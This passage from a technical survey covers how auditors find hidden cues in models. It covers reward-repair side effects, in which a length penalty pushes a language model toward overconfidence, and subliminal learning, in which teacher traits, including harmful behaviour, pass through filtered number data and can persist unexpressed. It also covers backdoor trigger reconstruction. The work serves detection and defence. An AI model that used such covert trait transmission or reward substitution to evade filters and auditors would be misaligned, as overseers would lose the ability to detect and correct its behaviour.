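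The usual remedy for a cue such as length is to subtract its contribution from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show why this can fail even if the subtraction is exact. Let $\phi_i$ be the cue, $\tilde{R}$ the learned reward, and $g_i$ the cue's coefficient in the best linear fit to the reward on a fixed set of audit answers. The repaired reward is

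$$\tilde{R}'(x,y) = \tilde{R}(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

On the audit answers, the coefficient for length is now zero and the others haven't changed, so the repair looks perfect. But training changes which answers the language model writes. In the standard setting, which also penalises it for moving far from its starting behaviour $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(\tilde{R}(x,y)/\beta),$$

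where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its start. Take $\beta = 1$ and a reward that gives one point for a long answer and one for a confident answer. Suppose that long answers are usually hedged:

| Answer | Share before training | Share after training | Share after training with the length point removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, hedged | 40% | 36% | 22% |
| Short, hedged | 10% | 3% | 5% |
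| Long, confident | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Short, confident | 40% | 36% | 58% |

The share of confident answers rises from 61% with the original reward to 73% with the repaired one, although the reward for confidence is the same. The reward for length had kept this share lower by favouring long, hedged answers.

Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a published reward model, with four runs at each penalty setting. The penalty subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). It shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed during training, so the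 penalty caused these effects.

They describe this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. A simpler mechanism could also contribute. Hedging takes words, so a model under pressure to be brief may drop its hedges regardless of how the reward model scores them. Training with the length penalty alone would help separate the two explanations. In either case, measuring only length would have made the penalty look successful.

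To judge a repair, Lamparth and colleagues look at the true quality of the trained model's answers and at the spurious features that the repair did not target:

| True quality | Other spurious features stay put | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No benefit | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

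They prove that success, substitution and overcorrection can produce identical scores on the audit answers, even if the auditor knows the true quality of each answer. Telling them apart requires the answers that the language model writes after training. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with enough evidence to establish success, though the repairs may still have worked. They recommend optimising at least two language models against the repaired reward, for example by having each write several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. They also recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

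### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case in which people inspecting the data could not identify a cue, as they could with length or confidence. They used a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text) to tell a language model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to the trait, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and found that it also transmitted broadly harmful behaviour.

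Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences could carry the preference too. Their teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals, and another language model kept only the paraphrases that scored above 0.95 out of 1 for fidelity. Students of a teacher that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a teacher without the preference. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles and 2 to 4 points for owls, wolves and elephants. The owl result was not statistically significant.

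The teachers also paraphrased insults, such as a sentence calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The effects were about the same, at 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Paraphrasing is therefore an unreliable way to clean a dataset, because it removes the original author's wording but adds traces of the paraphrasing model.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. They compared the model's activations $h$ with the trait prompt and with a neutral one, and averaged the difference over many inputs $x$:

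$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big].$$

Adding this vector to the activations of an unmodified model made it act much as if it had been given the prompt. Training on the resulting numbers produced a similar vector in the student. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer, and undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the preference.

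The vector makes the model more likely to mention owls and slightly changes which numbers it generates. A filter for owls can catch only the first effect. The effect on numbers depends on how that particular model represents things, so the preference can't easily be recovered from the numbers using a different model. When Blank and colleagues applied vectors from a model called OLMo, OLMo became worse at predicting numbers generated by another model, Qwen. In terms of usable information, the numbers contain a cue available mainly to copies of the model that generated them.

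Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) note in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that transfer is possible between models that don't share a base when the training text covers a broad range of subjects.

### How robust the effect is

Later experiments confirm the effect but show that it depends on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied students trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction. The rank of the correction limits how complex it can be. At rank 32, the share of Qwen's answers that named a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Lower and higher ranks generally produced weaker effects, and full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, produced none. Blank and colleagues also found no effect from full fine-tuning in three models.

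The title of Nief and colleagues' paper is probably too strong, because Hu and colleagues produced the effect without LoRA by training only the embedding matrix, which converts tokens to vectors. The most consistent results in the original work came from OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method is not public.

The system prompt matters as much as the training method. In the wolf experiment, the rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when Nief and colleagues deleted the default prompt that the student had seen in training. For other animals, the effect mostly disappeared when they switched off the trained correction only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt.

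An auditor could easily overlook a trait that a model has but doesn't express. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed an owl preference through ten generations, training each new copy of the base model only on numbers generated by the one before. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the teachers to 55.6% after one step and 21.1% after ten. The original model mentioned none in 300 answers. With the system prompt removed, the tenth generation never mentioned owls either, but its activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. Adding this shift to the original model's activations made it mention owls, even without the system prompt. The decay rates may not be typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers based on how many of their outputs passed the filter.

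### A cue in the training outputs

A classifier's shortcut, such as the source tag on a horse picture, is part of the input, and the classifier responds to it each time it appears. In subliminal learning, the teacher's trace is in the outputs that the student learns to imitate. The trace changes the student's weights, and the student then shows the teacher's preference when it answers questions that contain no numbers. Editing those questions would therefore never reveal where the preference came from. The trace is also not strictly a spurious feature, since there is no label for it to predict.

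But it exposes the same weakness in searching for named cues. People could name the preference and filter out every mention of it, but the filter missed the pattern in the numbers that carried it, which they could not name. An auditor who knows where the data came from can test the teacher directly, and Gisler and colleagues suggest this may still work.

Hu and colleagues found a way to make the trace readable. They keep the original model's weights $\theta_0$ fixed and look for the system prompt $s$ that best predicts the data:

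$$\min_s\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x, s)\big].$$

They prove that, with unlimited and unfiltered data, the teacher's own prompt gives the minimum. Trying every possible prompt is impossible, so their method, SALVE, approximates the search:

1. Replace the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and train them to predict the data.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into ordinary sentences.
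3. Build the prompt one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict a sample of 256 training examples.

SALVE produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. An earlier method that also has the model put trained vectors into words succeeded in 17. Seven other kinds of prompt search never named the right animal, though some found gibberish strings that predicted the numbers fairly well. SALVE also identified the animal when the student model had picked up no preference, so testing only the student would have missed a trace in the data.

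Another test applied SALVE to pairs of real answers. A small model had selected 25,000 pairs from 740,000 because they fitted a prompt for flattery or malice, though they appeared unrelated to it. For almost all of the five models tested, at least one of three runs recovered a prompt that described the trait. Randomly chosen pairs almost always produced generic prompts.

The recovered prompt can include invented content, such as a digression about carbohydrates in a prompt about flattery, and a single prompt may capture only the strongest effect in a dataset. Hu and colleagues tested only data built to contain a trace. An auditor should also run the search on comparable data without the suspected trace, and check whether the recovered prompt predicts held-out examples better than the default prompt.

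## Searching for the transformation that reveals a cue

Hu and colleagues could search for the trace in their number sequences because they knew the answer would be a system prompt. Someone auditing images usually doesn't know whether to look in the spectrum, in the compression blocks or somewhere else, so they have to search over representations as well as cues. Two existing methods do part of this. One learns to hide whatever makes a task easy, and the other looks for a planted cue in an unknown representation.

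### A network that hides what makes a task easy

*Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Minderer, Bachem and colleagues, 2020) studies networks trained on pretext tasks, whose labels come from the data rather than from people. In one such task, software rotates a photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network has to predict the angle. The task is meant to make the network learn about objects, but if the photograph has a text watermark, the network can get the angle from the orientation of the text.

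They placed a small second network, called a lens, in front of the first. The lens $g$ alters each picture $x_i$ slightly before the main network $f$ receives it. The main network trains to lower the task loss $\ell$, while the lens trains to raise it, by minimising

$$L_{\text{lens}} = -\sum_i \ell\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_i \|x_i - g(x_i)\|^2.$$

The first part, the adversarial term, rewards the lens for making the task harder. The second, the reconstruction term, penalizes it for every change to a pixel. A large $\lambda$ increases this penalty, so the lens makes only the changes that most reduce the main network's performance.

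To test the idea, Minderer and colleagues planted two shortcuts, a small arrow and a slight shift between the colour channels, that each revealed which way was up. A simple classifier built on the resulting features recognised objects with 17.8% accuracy for the arrow and 19.3% for the colour shift. With the lens, accuracy was 76.8% and 73.5%, compared with 81.8% on pictures without a planted shortcut.

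On ordinary photographs, the lens removed cues that nobody had specified in advance, and subtracting the altered picture from the original shows what they were. For the rotation task, they included watermarks and text. For a task about the relative position of two patches, they were mainly the faint colour fringes that camera optics leave at sharp edges. Earlier researchers had been surprised to find networks using these fringes.

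It also hid the eyes and noses of dogs, even at the highest of the several $\lambda$ settings compared. Eyes and noses make it easy to tell which way up a dog is, but they are also legitimate features for recognising one. A search for whatever makes a task easy will find legitimate features as well as spurious ones, and a person has to separate them.

The reconstruction term influences which cues the lens finds. In a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, removing the faint wave from the earlier example, one grey level high, adds a penalty of $4096 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 2048$. Repainting a 10 by 10 pixel tag that differs from its surroundings by 50 levels adds 250,000, and changing the brightness of the whole picture by 10 levels adds 409,600. The term therefore suits a search for faint stripes but discourages large shifts of colour or brightness. Minderer and colleagues think this is why the lens could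 not replace a preprocessing step that standardised colours.

*Localized Shortcut Removal* (Müller, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) adapted the lens to ordinary classifiers. One network marks where to edit, another paints the replacement, and the penalty depends on how much of the picture they edit beyond an allowed area. When a coloured dot revealed the class, the lens raised accuracy on clean pictures from 28.5% to 70.5%, close to the 75.1% of a network trained without the dot. It raised accuracy from 51.9% to 74.1% when the cue was a logo, but only from 52.4% to 61.0% when it was a text watermark across the whole picture. The best allowed area was about the area of the cue, which an auditor looking for an unknown cue would not know.

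On chest X-rays, the same method erased text and markers from the corners. Müller and colleagues had no unmarked X-rays to test on, so the evidence that this helped comes from attribution maps, which shifted towards the lungs. The researchers leave cues that cover the whole image to future work.

### A search for triggers in an unknown representation

A backdoor is a rule that an attacker trains into a network so that it outputs a label of the attacker's choice when a trigger is present, such as a yellow square in the corner of the image. Security researchers have developed methods to reconstruct this planted cue from the trained network. Most look for a small, fixed pattern of pixels and work badly if the trigger is a photo filter or a slight warping of the image.

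Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, search for the representation and the trigger together. They describe a picture with a trigger as

$$\tilde{x} = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot t\big),$$

where $\phi$ maps the picture to another representation, the mask $m$ selects which components to change, $t$ holds their new values, and $\odot$ multiplies component by component. The function $\phi^{-1}$ then turns the result back into pixels.

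The four-pixel row 3, 1, 7, 5 shows why this helps. Let $\phi$ be the Fourier transform, let the mask select only the wave that repeats twice across the row, and let $t$ raise its strength from 1 to 2. The row becomes 4, 0, 8, 4. This edit changes one component of the spectrum but all four pixels, so a search limited to small patches of pixels would miss it.

Because $\phi$ is unknown, two neural networks stand in for it. Both are U-Nets, a design that takes in a picture and puts out another of the same size. The network $P$ plays the part of $\phi$ and $Q$ plays the part of $\phi^{-1}$. The search adjusts both of them, together with $m$ and $t$, until the audited network gives the target label $y_t$ to the edited pictures. It repeats this for every possible label. Four constraints keep the answer meaningful:

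1. **Invertibility.** Turning a picture into the new representation and back must return nearly the same picture, so $\|Q(P(x)) - x\| < 0.01$. Otherwise $Q$ could alter the picture by itself, and the mask would no longer show what had changed.
2. **Mask size.** The mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation. With a larger one, the search could replace most of the picture with an example of the target class.
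3. **Similarity.** The edited picture must have an SSIM above 0.85 with the original, because attackers want triggers that people overlook. Without this constraint, the search produced pictures whose content was hard to recognise.
4. **Disentanglement.** The trigger has to work whatever else the picture shows. To check this, the method takes up to 10% of the internal activations from a picture with the trigger and the rest from a different, clean picture. The network must still give the target label.

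The last constraint distinguishes a backdoor from the many small changes that can fool an ordinary network. Without it, the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers on new pictures fell from 94.25% to 64.56% in one network. Removing a constraint can't make the best possible solution worse on the pictures used in the search, so the search probably found changes that worked mainly on those pictures, of which there were only ten per class.

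Wang and colleagues tested eight kinds of trigger on nine network designs. The reconstructed triggers produced the target label 95.6% of the time on average. The next table compares UNICORN with four methods that search only in pixels, all on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | UNICORN | Pixel-only methods |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch | 99.6% | 89.5% to 94.6% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 99.7% | 88.2% to 91.7% |
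| Regular stripes | 99.2% | 86.9% to 91.3% |
| "1977" photo filter | 96.5% | 63.6% to 69.9% |
| "Kelvin" photo filter | 94.6% | 63.5% to 67.5% |
| "Moon" photo filter | 97.5% | 68.0% to 73.9% |
| Slight warping | 100.0% | 61.9% to 64.9% |
| Fewer colour levels | 99.3% | 49.0% to 60.2% |

Pixel-only search worked on the stripes because they were the same pattern of pixels in every picture. It did much worse when the change depended on the picture, as with a filter or a warp.

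The reconstructed patch had the right colour and was in the right corner, but a high success rate doesn't show that the search found the attacker's exact trigger, because a similar trigger can also set off a backdoor. The learned representation also has no label, so an auditor can look at the edited pictures but can't tell from $P$ that the trigger was, say, a filter.

### Natural cues are harder than triggers

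The formula applies unchanged to natural spurious features. It describes an edit to a few components of a representation, which is what an auditor needs to test a stripe in the spectrum or a ripple in the compression blocks. The invertibility constraint and the limit on the mask remain useful for the same reasons.

The target label does not carry over to natural cues. An attacker trains the network to give one label whenever the trigger appears, but a natural cue usually adds some evidence to the other evidence in the picture, and can favour several classes at once. The disentanglement constraint would reject many natural cues. For example, when Zhang and colleagues grafted high frequencies from one photograph onto another, they hardly ever misled a network. An auditor therefore has to measure an average shift in the network's scores and find another way to exclude arbitrary changes that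 happen to fool the network. One way is to take the new values $t$ only from real pictures, which keeps every component within its natural range.

A search for natural cues also has no clean model to compare with, because every network trained on the same data may have learned the cue. UNICORN, which looks for planted backdoors, reports one if a reconstructed trigger succeeds more than 90% of the time. Its developers could check this rule because they had trained 20 clean networks and 20 with a backdoor for each of three triggers. UNICORN classified 92.5% to 97.5% of them correctly. The pixel-only methods did as well on patches but classified only 50% to 57.5% correctly on the filter, where guessing gives 50%. Without clean networks, researchers can use placebo edits to estimate false alarms and planted cues to test what the search can find.

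### A general procedure with two scores

The procedure below is a proposal. Researchers have demonstrated its parts separately, but have not used them together to get from an unknown representation to a natural cue that a network relies on.

1. Choose a family of transformations and write it down before looking at any results.
2. Set aside held-out pictures, split by patient, photographer or hospital so that the two parts have no source in common.
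3. Remove the named cues, and cover the object if possible, so that legitimate features don't dominate the search.
4. Score every transformation by how much usable information it adds.
5. For the best ones, find the components that carry the information, edit them, and score the original network's reaction.
6. Repeat both scores on the held-out pictures, with a correction for the number of transformations tried.

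The first score concerns the data. For a transformation $\tau$, it is the gain in usable information,

$$G(\tau) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(\tau(X) \to Y) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \tau(X)).$$

The second form holds because the uncertainty without any input is the same in both terms and cancels. In practice, the auditor trains one model on the original pictures and another of the same kind on the transformed ones, then subtracts the second model's average loss from the first's. The error bound that Xu and colleagues prove typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as many pictures.

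The second score concerns the network. Let $s(x)$ be its score for a class, and let $\tilde{x}$ be the picture after an edit of the form that UNICORN uses, with $t$ taken from a picture of another class. A placebo edit changes other components by a similar amount. The reaction is

$$R(\phi, m) = \mathbb{E}\,|s(\tilde{x}) - s(x)| - \mathbb{E}\,|s(\tilde{x}_{\text{placebo}}) - s(x)|.$$

The absolute values matter because some pictures may shift up and others down, as happens when a cue works like XOR.

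A large $G$ with $R$ near zero means that the data contain a cue the network doesn't use, or that the edit failed to change the cue. A large $R$ with no gain may mean that the network is sensitive to something unrelated to the label, or that the test model could already detect the cue from the pixels.

That second possibility is a flaw in the first score. If the test model is as capable as the audited network and has as many pictures to learn from, it will learn the stripe from the pixels just as the network did. The gain from transforming the pictures is then about zero for the cues that matter most. Using a weaker test model or a smaller training set avoids this, but the auditor has to guess how weak or how small it should be.

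### Rissanen data analysis

Description length removes some of the guesswork. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, ask how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the inputs. A function $f$ is useful if access to its output makes the message shorter:

$$\mathcal{L}(y_{1:N} \mid x_{1:N}, f) < \mathcal{L}(y_{1:N} \mid x_{1:N}).$$

The shortest possible message is impossible to compute, so they estimate it by sending the labels in blocks. The first block costs what it would cost to guess. Sender and receiver then train the same model on the labels sent so far, use its predictions to encode the next block, and train again. Let $B_s$ be the set of examples in block $s$, and let $q_s$ be the model trained on all the blocks before it, with $q_1$ a plain guess. For $S$ blocks, the total is

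$$\sum_{s=1}^{S}\,\sum_{n \in B_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_s(y_n \mid x_n)}.$$

This rewards fast learning as well as good final predictions. Suppose there are 1,000 labels of two equally common kinds, and each label takes 1 bit until the model learns the cue and 0.1 bits afterwards. If the model learns the cue from 64 examples of the spectrum, the message takes about $64 + 936 \times 0.1 \approx 158$ bits. If it needs 512 examples of the raw pixels, the message takes about $512 + 488 \times 0.1 \approx 561$ bits. Both models end up equally accurate, so comparing their final losses would show no gain, but the description lengths differ by about 400 bits.

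Perez and colleagues split the data into nine blocks, the first containing 64 examples, and chose among several kinds of model to encode each block so that the result depended less on any one of them. On MultiNLI, access to word order shortened the message from 75% to 50% of the length that guessing alone would require. Earlier studies had shuffled the words given to models already trained on normal text and concluded that word order hardly mattered. Those studies measured how much particular models relied on word order, while description length measures how much word order helps in predicting the dataset's labels.

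In a set of film reviews, masculine words were more useful than feminine words for predicting sentiment, although feminine words were more frequent (2.7% of words, compared with 2.2%). Counting words would not have revealed this. In each case, however, someone chose the function to test. Perez and colleagues list discovering biases automatically as future work.

### A fixed library

The simplest family to search is a list of standard transformations. (The hierarchical search for frequency shortcuts searches within one entry on such a list.) In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) applied such a list to the task of identifying which of three large web collections a picture came from, where any cue is legitimate. They trained a new classifier on each version of the pictures. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

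| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original pictures | 82.0% |
| High frequencies only | 79.2% |
| Pictures compressed and rebuilt by a neural network | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
| Low frequencies only | 70.4% |
| The type of object at each pixel | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| The pixels in random order | 52.2% |
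| The average colour | 48.5% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the collections differ mainly in what their pictures show and the shapes of objects. They suggest low-level traces matter less, because compressing and rebuilding the pictures, which should have removed many of these traces, lowered accuracy by less than five points.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) dispute this in *What Are We Really Measuring?*. Pictures in the three collections typically differ in size, and resizing them all to 224 by 224 pixels leaves traces of the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks on the same task, then fed them 1,000 meaningless textures generated at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in the DataComp collection. The networks assigned 75–83% of the textures to DataComp. Shrinking every picture to 112 pixels and enlarging it again before training reduced accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%.

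They also found a transformation that raised accuracy. They shrank each picture to 224 pixels, enlarged it to its original size and subtracted the original, which leaves only what resizing had changed. Networks trained on these differences were right 88.5% to 89.4% of the time, better than networks trained on the pictures themselves. This gain doesn't show that the transformation made a cue easier to use that was already available to the original networks, because the differences came from the full-sized files and may contain information that the resized pictures had already lost. The test with textures is better evidence, since it examines what those networks responded to.

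The content of the pictures probably matters too, because captions alone gave 63.8%, and a one-sentence caption can contain little information about a picture's size. Even so, the dispute shows the weakness of a fixed library of transformations. Zeng and colleagues' list was long and sensible, but nothing on it isolated the original size, and size-dependent sharpness could have survived several of the transformations, including the outlines. An auditor can't assume that a transformation keeps only the kind of information it is named after.

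### Learned transformations

Learning the transformation, as UNICORN does, removes the need for a list, but a sufficiently flexible transformation can find almost anything. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) studies maps from a network's internal activations to the steps of an algorithm the network might be carrying out. It proves that, under mild conditions, unrestricted maps can match any algorithm perfectly to any network. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random weights.

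The maps also worked on held-out test data, so testing on held-out pictures may not expose this error. A better safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the audited network. If the search finds a cue there too, the result comes from the transformation rather than from anything the network learned.

Limiting the transformation helps too. An auditor could start with linear invertible maps, which include the Fourier transform and wavelets. But for a grey picture of 64 by 64 pixels, an unrestricted linear map has $4096^2$, or about 16.8 million, adjustable numbers, far more than a few thousand pictures can determine. Learning only a few settings, such as the width and direction of a set of filters, would be safer. Nobody has shown how well such a restricted search finds natural cues.

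### Programs and agents

A third option is to have a language model write the transformations as code. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) does this to build classifiers. The language model writes short functions that each turn an input into a number. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, trains on all the numbers, and each function receives a score for how much it helps. The language model then receives the best functions and a random selection of the others, with their scores, and writes more.

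A second version grows a single decision tree by finding the branch with the most errors and requesting a function that would separate the examples there. This is useful for an audit because a cue may matter only for pictures that other features are not enough to classify. Across chess positions, small images and texts written by people or AI, the resulting classifiers were often about as accurate as neural networks.

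Code is easy to read and to rerun on new data, but it needs checking. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which applies the same approach to DNA and RNA sequences, allows only approved operations in the code. If a function crashes, takes too long or gives the same value for every input, the language model gets one attempt to repair it.

Both systems look for features that predict the label, so using them to audit a network would also require the second score, and that combination is untested. For images, Poesia and Sampaio's language model was given the class names but not the images, so its ideas came from general knowledge, and the names "benign" and "malignant" do not suggest a stripe from a camera. Asking several language models may not help much. *SpurLens* (2025), which uses a language model to list possible spurious objects for each class, found that other models proposed largely similar lists. Giving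 the language model the names of the cameras, file formats and preprocessing steps would probably add more variety than using a second model.

Agents can also run the experiments. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) presents SAIA, which uses a language model to investigate an image classifier. SAIA examines the pictures that the classifier scores highest, proposes a cue, and tests it by generating or editing pictures. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model describes new pictures with and without the cue, an image generator draws them, and the classifier scores them. If the two groups' scores don't differ enough, SAIA revises its conclusion and tries again. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

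SAIA's developers built 130 models with known reliance on cues such as colour, setting or a person's age. When the reliance was strong, another language model judged SAIA's description more accurate in about 60% of comparisons with three rival methods, where 50% would mean equal performance. In widely used models, SAIA found that CLIP recognises scientists partly by traditional laboratory settings and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crossings to detect pedestrians.

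Ten other models each relied on two cues. SAIA found both cues in four of the five models that needed them together, but in only one of the five where either was enough. Five models of each kind are too few for a precise comparison. Li and colleagues think SAIA tends to stop once it has found one cue. The OR rule causes the same difficulty for ablation.

All of these planted cues can be described in words, because the test models used written descriptions to detect most of them. An image generator can draw a laboratory on request but can't reliably draw the noise of a particular sensor. An agent that could also write transformations, edit pictures in the new representation and convert them back would remove this limit. *UNMASK* does something similar for text, using code to detect a pattern and edits to remove it.

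The three families compare as follows:

| Family | What it can find | Form of the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed library | Cues that a listed transformation isolates | A named transformation | Misses whatever is not on the list |
| Learned invertible networks | Cues in representations that nobody listed | Edited pictures | Can find an effect in any network if too flexible |
| Programs from a language model | Cues that short code can compute | Readable code | Proposals follow what the language model already knows |

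It makes sense to start with a library of transformations, since searching it takes little compute and the results are easy to interpret. Programs can extend the library. Learned networks are best kept for cases where a model still predicts the label and no other method explains how.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A network classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and half of them are malignant. The auditor has removed rulers and coloured patches, made all the pictures the same size and covered the lesions. The network is still right about 80% of the time, so some cue must remain.

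The auditor takes 4,000 of the covered pictures, sets aside 1,000 from separate patients, and applies a library of six transformations. For each version, a small network learns to predict the diagnosis. The scores are usable information in bits, out of a possible 1:

| Version of the pictures | Search pictures | Held-out pictures | Gain on held-out pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.21 | 0.20 | – |
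| Greyscale | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Brightness histogram | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.16 |
| Shuffled patches of 16 by 16 pixels | 0.19 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Wavelet strengths | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Wave strengths in JPEG blocks | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Fourier strengths | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

The transformations that added no information still narrow the search. Greyscale pictures are almost as informative as the originals, so the cue has little to do with colour. The histogram loses most of the information, so the arrangement of the pixels matters. Shuffling patches loses little information, so the cue must fit inside a 16-pixel patch. The small gain from wavelets disappeared on the held-out pictures and was probably chance.

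The Fourier strengths stand out. If a model's confidence matches its accuracy, 0.20 bits of information corresponds to being right about 76% of the time, and 0.58 bits to about 92%. Comparing the average spectra of the two classes shows one sharp peak, which corresponds to a stripe that repeats every eight pixels and is stronger in the malignant pictures.

When the auditor swaps the strength of this wave between malignant and benign pictures, the original network's score changes by 1.7 log-odds on average, enough to move a probability from 50% to about 85%. Doing the same with a neighbouring wave changes the score by 0.2. The reaction $R$ is therefore 1.7 − 0.2 = 1.5, so the network relies on the stripe.

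The JPEG blocks might have revealed either a second cue or the stripe again, because the blocks and the stripe are both eight pixels wide. To find out which, the auditor filters the stripe out of every picture and repeats the scoring. The information in the blocks falls from 0.43 to 0.03 bits, so almost all of it came from the stripe.

Removing the stripe lowers the original network's accuracy on the held-out pictures from 80% to 58%. With 1,000 pictures, 58% is still clearly better than guessing, so at least one more cue remains. The auditor runs the library again on the filtered pictures.

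## Confirming a candidate and deciding when to stop

The auditor in the worked example tried only six transformations and compared the stripe with only one other wave. A real search may try hundreds of transformations, so some will look useful by chance. Editing a picture can also change a network's output regardless of what the edit removes. Even if the network does rely on a cue that nobody can see, the cue may be a real sign of what the network is supposed to recognise.

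One example comes from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a network that predicted a person's sex from these photographs with an AUC of 0.97. According to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this task. Researchers have since tried to find out what such networks detect.

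### Ruling out the edit itself

Converting a picture to its spectrum and back without editing it shows how much of an edit's effect comes from the conversion. The Fourier transform is exactly invertible in theory, but software often rounds the result to whole grey levels and clips values below 0 or above 255. In a flat area, rounding erases a wave less than half a grey level high. If the model's score shifts as much after the conversion alone as after the edit, the auditor has measured only the effect of the conversion. Keeping the pixel values as decimals usually fixes this if the model accepts them. Learned transformations like UNICORN's are only approximately invertible, so this check matters more for them.

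Control edits should be in the same representation as the real edit and change the pixels by the same amount. Low frequencies are much stronger than high ones in most photographs, so deleting a low one is a bigger edit. Adding or subtracting waves of equal height avoids the problem. It also takes many controls. If $b$ of $N$ control edits affect the score at least as much as the real one, the p-value is

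$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + N}.$$

A candidate that beats all 99 controls has a p-value of 0.01. The worked example uses only one control, a neighbouring wave, so its p-value can't be lower than 0.5.

Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, uses this kind of control on a network's internal features to test whether disease classifiers built on general-purpose image models use the patient's age and sex. Sharma removed one direction for age and one for sex from the features, then retrained the classifier and measured the loss of AUC. For the control, Sharma randomly shuffled the ages and sexes among the patients and removed the resulting directions. In an early layer of one model, removing the real directions lowered the AUC for enlarged hearts by 0.023, but removing the random ones lowered it by 0.024 on average. Without the control, the 0.023 drop would have looked like a substantial effect.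 In a deeper layer, on retinal photographs, removing two random directions lowered the AUC by less than 0.001, so a control result from one layer is a poor guide to another.

### Correcting for everything the search tried

If an auditor tests 200 useless transformations and accepts every one with a p-value below 5%, about ten will pass (200 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the chance that none passes is $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 30,000. Searching a spectrum for peaks produces even more false positives. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels contains 2,050 distinct waves, so about 100 useless ones would pass.

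The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00025 for 200 transformations. This is too strict when the transformations overlap, as filters with similar cut-offs do. A permutation test of the best score takes the overlap into account:

1. Shuffle the labels among the patients, keeping each patient's pictures together.
2. Run the whole search again and record only the best score.
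3. Repeat this 99 times.
4. Compare the real best score with the 99 others, using the formula above.

If the real score beats them all, the p-value is 0.01, however many transformations the search tried.

Shuffling the labels tests whether any transformed picture carries information about the label. In the worked example, even the unchanged pictures carried 0.20 bits, so testing whether a transformation adds information requires a different method. The auditor can keep the original labels and compare the losses of a model trained with the transformation and a model trained without it on each held-out patient. If the transformation makes no difference, the two losses are interchangeable. The auditor therefore swaps them for about half of the patients, chosen at random, using the same swaps for every transformation, and records the largest gain across the transformations. Repeating this many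 times is quick because it requires no retraining.

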